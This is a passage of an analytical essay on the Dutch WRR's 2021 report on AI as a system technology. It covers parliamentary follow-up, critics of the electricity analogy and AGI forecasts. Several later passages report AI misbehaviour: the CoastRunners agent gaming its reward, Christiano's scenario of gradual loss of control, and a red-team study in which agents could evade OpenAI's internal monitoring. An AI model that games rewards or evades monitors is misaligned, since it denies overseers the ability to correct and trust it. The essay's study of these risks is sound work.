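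The house rejected the motion on 4 April. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), fifteen parliamentary groups and independent members supported it, from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks on the left to the PVV and the orthodox Protestant SGP on the right. The four governing parties and Forum voor Democratie voted against it and together had a majority. D66, one of the governing parties, opposed the motion even though its MP Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a centre of expertise in January. The vote therefore reflected support for the cabinet more than any view of AI.

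On the same day, a large majority adopted a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski that asked for a comprehensive vision on new AI products such as generative AI. The government wrote one, and the cabinet's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen* lists it as the response to this motion. Parliament got a policy paper on the newest technology, but not the permanent organization that the WRR had thought necessary for any system technology.

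### Influence or coincidence

Much of what the cabinet listed in 2022 predated the report. The AI Coalition and the cabinet's strategic action plan for AI dated from 2019. The strategy it cited for training civil servants appeared in September 2021, two months before *Opgave AI*, and its guideline on government algorithms was also from 2021. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act.

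Van Weerdenburg asked Adriaansens why a government would request advice and then not use it, and whether the cabinet had simply done everything itself in the meantime. According to the Tweede Kamer, the minister answered that the report and the policy had developed alongside each other, with a change of cabinet in between, and that "it could well be" that nobody had connected them sufficiently. Her answer is unusually candid and fits the dates, but it doesn't rule out influence before publication. Many of the people the WRR interviewed worked for ministries and regulators, so ideas could have passed both ways while the council was writing, though this would be very hard to trace.

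The report had a more visible effect on members of parliament, who used it to put pressure on the cabinet and sometimes went beyond what it said. In March 2023, for example, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) cited the WRR in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* to support "AI alignment", research into making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The WRR had written about public values, but its advice was mostly about institutions and hardly about how to build such systems.

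### The same request under other names

The parties that had voted down a central body for AI revived the idea within months. In *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (October 2023), the two members referred to the WRR's coordination centre and asked for an independent "rapid response team" of experts by early 2024. They added that the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Germany and Belgium already had a central advisory structure. *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), from the same day, made a similar comparison with other European countries, and the house adopted that motion (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023*, 2023). The cabinet's overview of motions includes a request from the two members to study whether a Dutch advisory body on AI would be useful and whether an existing organization could take on the work.

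On 2 October 2025, the house adopted a motion for an AI council of independent experts who would advise the government on their own initiative. The Tweede Kamer lists D66 and the ChristenUnie among the parties in favour, although both had helped to defeat the coordination centre in 2023. The WRR's centre would have connected ministries, agencies and regulators with one another, while an AI council would advise them from outside.

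The state secretary for digitalisation, now Eddie van Marum, had advised against this motion too. In a letter of 9 December, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), Van Marum wrote that the government already had enough advisers on AI, naming the WRR first, and that new structures might overlap or get in one another's way. Van Marum therefore gave the task to the new council for the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, an agreement between four tiers of government and the public service agencies that has AI as one of its priorities. The council includes government members as well as outside experts from business and science, so it is not quite what the house had asked for. In the same letter, Van Marum answered a request for a single government digital service with the argument Adriaansens had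 used in 2023, that such a service is a means and not a goal.

More than fifty professors and other experts were not satisfied, and in January 2026 they asked Rianne Letschert, who was leading the coalition talks, to include an independent AI council in the coalition agreement. The VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) reports that they wanted the council to have a basis in law and no seats for individual companies. They described AI as a "system-level transformation". Like the WRR's similar term, this implies that AI is too broad for the existing ministries and advisers to handle separately. Van Marum's letter had mentioned the WRR but had not used the term "system technology".

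The disagreement over sectors also continued. In April 2026, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Patijn* (2026) called for a plan for each sector in the EU's strategy for applying AI, drawn up with employers and workers under the lead of the responsible ministers. State secretary Aerdts of economic affairs advised against it. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie*, Aerdts shared the sense of urgency but objected to where the motion placed responsibility for the plans. Three and a half years after the cabinet declined to choose an AI identity, the government was still reluctant to direct AI sector by sector.

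The Dutch cabinet moved further on the WRR's fifth task, positioning. In December 2025, in reply to its advisory council on international affairs, it announced that it was developing an international AI strategy, which it had promised after a motion of May 2024. The strategy existed by the time the cabinet answered written questions from parliament in 2026. In those answers it acknowledged that the Netherlands depends on American suppliers for the most advanced AI. The WRR had warned about dependence on private suppliers in 2021.

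## Does the comparison with electricity and the car hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for how slowly organizations adapt to AI, but it is a poor guide to AI that can act and do research by itself. Hardly anyone who responded publicly to the WRR's report disputed the comparison, and almost no one pointed out this limitation.

### Few named critics

Several of the first responses simply endorsed the report. Geert-Jan Houben, who was in charge of AI at TU Delft, thought the parallel with electricity showed that AI would affect society as a whole for decades, according to Delta's *AI is here to stay, but how can we avoid undesirable consequences?*. Kees van der Klauw, the manager of the Dutch AI Coalition, wrote that the coalition "fully supports" the conclusions. The WRR had interviewed him, and he found its advice very much in line with what the coalition already wanted.

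In the spring of 2022, the lower house's committee on digital affairs asked several organizations for written comments on what its priorities should be and where the law had gaps. It did not ask whether AI resembles electricity. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom wrote only about regulation. Its *schriftelijke inbreng kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022) objected that the draft AI Act gave citizens no way to check a decision that an AI system had made about them. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2022), the national human rights institute, was mostly concerned about unnoticed discrimination. Neither disputed the comparison. The Existential Risk Observatory, which Salon's *Otto Barten* describes as an Amsterdam nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction, does not seem to have responded to the report.

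Two of the comments to parliament raise a problem for the comparison. One is *Versterking kennispositie AI commissie Digitale Zaken* (2022) by the Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society. The institute shares the WRR's broad view of AI but argues that AI cannot be separated from other digital technologies. In a smart thermostat, for example, sensors collect data about the residents, algorithms analyse it, and another device switches the heating on or off. The institute adds that only a concrete application shows who stands to win or lose.

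If that is right, digital technology as a whole may be a better counterpart to electricity than AI. Sheikh and colleagues address a version of this objection, citing Alessandro Nuvolari, who argues that whole blocks of innovations bring about technological revolutions and puts semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment in one block. They answer that a system technology always works as part of a larger technical system. This deals with the thermostat, but it doesn't explain why the computer and AI count as two system technologies rather than one.

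The other comment came from Tom Demeyer of Waag, an Amsterdam organization that works on technology and society. Demeyer had reviewed the WRR's text before publication and thought the idea of AI as a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and information technology, had much merit. But Waag (2022) also called AI a special case, because developers design many deep-learning systems to capture a piece of culture in a model and reproduce it elsewhere. A system that has learned to predict reoffending from criminal cases in Florida would work poorly in Norway, which has too few cases to train its own. The mismatch is harder to see with very large models, because other companies build their products on them.

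Electric current is the same wherever it comes from, but how well an AI system works depends on the data it was trained on. Sheikh and colleagues describe an algorithm at Schiphol airport that had learned mainly from KLM's blue aircraft and failed to recognize a white one from Delta Air Lines. They use such cases to refute the myth that AI is neutral, but don't include the point in their list of differences between AI and earlier technologies. The list should include it because it matters to a small country that imports most of its AI.

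### The choice of cases

Some of the WRR's historical cases are not system technologies. To show that people distrust what seems artificial, Sheikh and colleagues cite margarine, which critics attacked as an unnatural form of butter. Some American opponents also thought it unpatriotic because its coconut oil came from farmers in the Philippines. The report also uses genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, on the grounds that they have "interesting parallels with AI".

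If margarine and electric light met the same kind of distrust, then the distrust has little to do with being a system technology. The fact that mobile phones met little resistance suggests the same. Demystifying AI may still be good advice, but that advice doesn't depend on classifying AI as a system technology. Many of these cases also come from a single book by Calestous Juma about social resistance to new technologies, so resistance is likely to be overrepresented among them.

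Sheikh and colleagues select their historical examples loosely enough to include margarine, so they could also have included nuclear weapons. They mention the prohibition of military uses of nuclear technology only once, as an exception to their lesson that regulation and success go together. Had they treated arms control as a precedent, they would probably have found a further task for the state: deciding whether some versions of a technology should exist at all and how countries can check on one another.

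Scholars of general-purpose technologies (GPTs) also disagree about which technologies belong in the category. In a footnote, Sheikh and colleagues refer to a critical analysis by the economic historian Alexander Field, *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008). The WRR changed the concept's name but kept the economists' three criteria, so Field's question also applies to "system technology".

In *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and examined how they influence policy. An official who thinks of AI as electricity will look for technical standards and qualified practitioners, while one who thinks of it as a weapon will look for export controls and treaties. Maas advises examining what an analogy implies before basing policy on it. The WRR did this more carefully than most people who compare AI with electricity, because it at least listed differences.

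### A horseless carriage?

Sheikh and colleagues supply a good argument against their own comparison. They borrow Shoshana Zuboff's term "horseless carriage syndrome" for the habit of seeing something new as an improved version of something familiar. People who saw the car as a carriage without a horse underestimated both its effect on society and its dangers. Sheikh and colleagues suspect we make the same mistake when we speak of "autonomous vehicles". They don't ask whether it is also a mistake to see AI as a new kind of electricity, and they title the last section of their book "The Internal Combustion Engine of the Twenty-First Century".

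A reasonable defence would be that *Mission AI* compares how societies adapt to technologies, not what the technologies do. The report warns against "linear extrapolations from the past" for this reason. In 1900, someone who knew the history of the railways could have correctly predicted that the car would need infrastructure, safety rules and some way for other people to object, without foreseeing specific uses such as the drive-in cinema.

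The comparison fails if the way a society adapts to AI depends on something that no earlier technology could do. People had to find the uses for electricity and make every improvement to it. If AI does part of that work, the process of adaptation will change in a way that has no precedent in the history of electricity. The WRR argues in its final chapter that unpredictability is no excuse to sit back. That is a good reason to prepare early, but a government would still have to work out which tasks to prepare for.

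### How long does embedding take now?

In an animation about the report, the WRR (2023) expected a major transition "during the coming decades". Sheikh and colleagues support this expectation with older cases and with online shopping. Amazon started in 1994, but online shopping didn't take off for more than two decades because it needed secure payment systems and regional distribution centres.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Like the WRR, they use the example of factories that were slow to benefit from electricity. They consider electricity "normal" too, so the word is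 not meant to belittle AI. They go further than the WRR in expecting these limits to hold even for much more capable AI.

AI's abilities, meanwhile, have grown very fast. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before an AI model's success rate falls to 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour, on tasks that mostly involved software. These results measure what AI can do when given a suitable task, which is separate from how many offices have rearranged their work around it.

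Use has also grown quickly. More than a billion people use AI. Anyone with a phone can get it, whereas electricians had to wire each building. But a person can use AI every day in an organization that has hardly adapted to it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots were already common at work, and many employers encouraged their use, but chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations studied. The WRR would have predicted this, although the surveys date from 2023 and 2024.

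The WRR also cited consultants' forecasts of large productivity gains within a decade, and half of that decade is over. A theory in which effects come late can explain their absence for a very long time, so results like the Danish ones are compatible with the WRR's view but don't confirm it.

Some effects of AI don't depend on anyone reorganizing. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, but everyone who runs software has more to repair, including organizations that have never adopted AI. The decades-long timeline that the WRR expected may therefore apply to most of the benefits but only some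 of the harms.

### Two "myths" about advanced AI

Sheikh and colleagues include "AI will soon equal humans" in their list of myths. They argue that impressive demonstrations hide how controlled the conditions are. For example, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, nearly 95 percent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages, so the victory showed skill at searching, not a command of language. They also borrow Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's comparison that climbing taller and taller trees will never get you to the moon to argue that human-level AI would need fundamental breakthroughs.

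Sheikh and colleagues did take the goal of building AGI seriously. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They side with Stuart Russell's reply that nobody is colonizing Mars, while companies are investing heavily in AGI. Russell finds it odd to build a train heading for a cliff and tell people not to worry because the fuel will run out first.

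The WRR's description of AI as a set of narrow tools is out of date. A single language model can write software, translate a letter and work on a mathematical problem. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, by solving five of the six problems.

The gap between demonstrations and ordinary work remains, though. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the models relied on first attempts in research tasks and struggled to pick out the key findings. This lends some support to a smaller forecast by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers (2023), in *Introduction*, that people would go on writing advisory reports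 like theirs.

Expert forecasts are now much earlier than the average of 2099 that the WRR cited. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Both have an interest in their company's success, and both may be wrong. But the dispute among people who know the technology well is now about when AGI will arrive. The arrival of AGI was also a forecast in 2021, and the WRR would have done better not to list it alongside the belief that AI is neutral, which is false.

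The other myth is that malign AI could turn against humans. Sheikh and colleagues quote Steven Pinker, who says that fearing this is like fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. A machine can be intelligent without seeking power. Sheikh and colleagues think the real danger is a machine that is very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal, which is the problem of value alignment. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family.

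Russell's more practical example is an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximize clicks. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by making its users more extreme, even though no one had asked for that and no malice was involved.

Researchers had already seen this happen in a simple experiment. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The system steered its boat in circles, hitting the same three targets again and again. The boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the system still scored higher on average than human players. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with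 human feedback, argued that through a similar mechanism, people could gradually lose control of society to AI systems that pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want.

The WRR's reasoning about goals was much better than the label "myth". A minister who read only the headings would have concluded that nobody needs to worry about losing control of AI, but the text below them explains how it could happen. The WRR then makes the problem seem less urgent by saying that malign AI would require AGI, which it considered very distant. It doesn't say the same of badly chosen goals, but none of its eleven recommendations is about value alignment.

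They moved on because they thought speculation distracts people from harm that is already happening. HCSS's *In de greep van AI* (2024), from a Dutch centre for strategic studies, makes nearly the same argument, that worries about superintelligence are not entirely unfounded in the long term but for now mostly distract from the sum of many smaller risks. The childcare benefits scandal is a strong reason to agree, because it harmed thousands of families without any advanced AI. But the argument depends on the larger danger being far away, so it weakens with every forecast that brings the date closer. By June 2025 the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025), which advises the government on foreign policy, had linked public unease about AI to its accelerating development and noted that some experts consider the technology an existential danger.

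### What the five tasks leave out

All five tasks assume that people decide when to use AI and what to use it for. The WRR noticed that AI can act on other technologies without a person in between, but treated this mainly as a question of responsibility and liability. The problem is different when an AI system acts in ways its developer did not intend.

The WRR prefers supervision by sector, which covers the use of AI but largely misses its development. A health inspectorate can check medical AI because a hospital uses it, but no inspectorate for health care or transport has any reason to look at a general model that a developer is still training or testing. The draft AI Act that the WRR knew had no duties for makers of general-purpose models. The EU added such duties to the final version, which partly fills this gap.

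Gradual regulation also takes time. In the WRR's main example, the Dutch rules for cars took 35 years, during which the car remained recognizably the same machine. The cabinet took ten months to answer the WRR's report. Even at the rate METR reported in 2025, the length of task that AI can handle would more than double in that time.

AI that does AI research could speed this up further, although it is hard to say by how much. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. People still seem to supply many of the important ideas, which gives governments some of the time that the WRR was counting on.

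*Mission AI* does not include a task of control, which would mean making sure that people can monitor, correct and stop an AI system, and settling who may decide to build a more capable one. Even monitoring is difficult. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents. They found that an agent could avoid monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

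The WRR could reply that control belongs under regulation, and it did want government to be able to "intervene in and adjust the process" later on. But the history it draws on offers little help with how to do that, because nobody doubted that people could switch off a generator or stop a car. Nuclear inspections are probably a more useful precedent, although an enrichment plant is much easier to find than a copy of a model.
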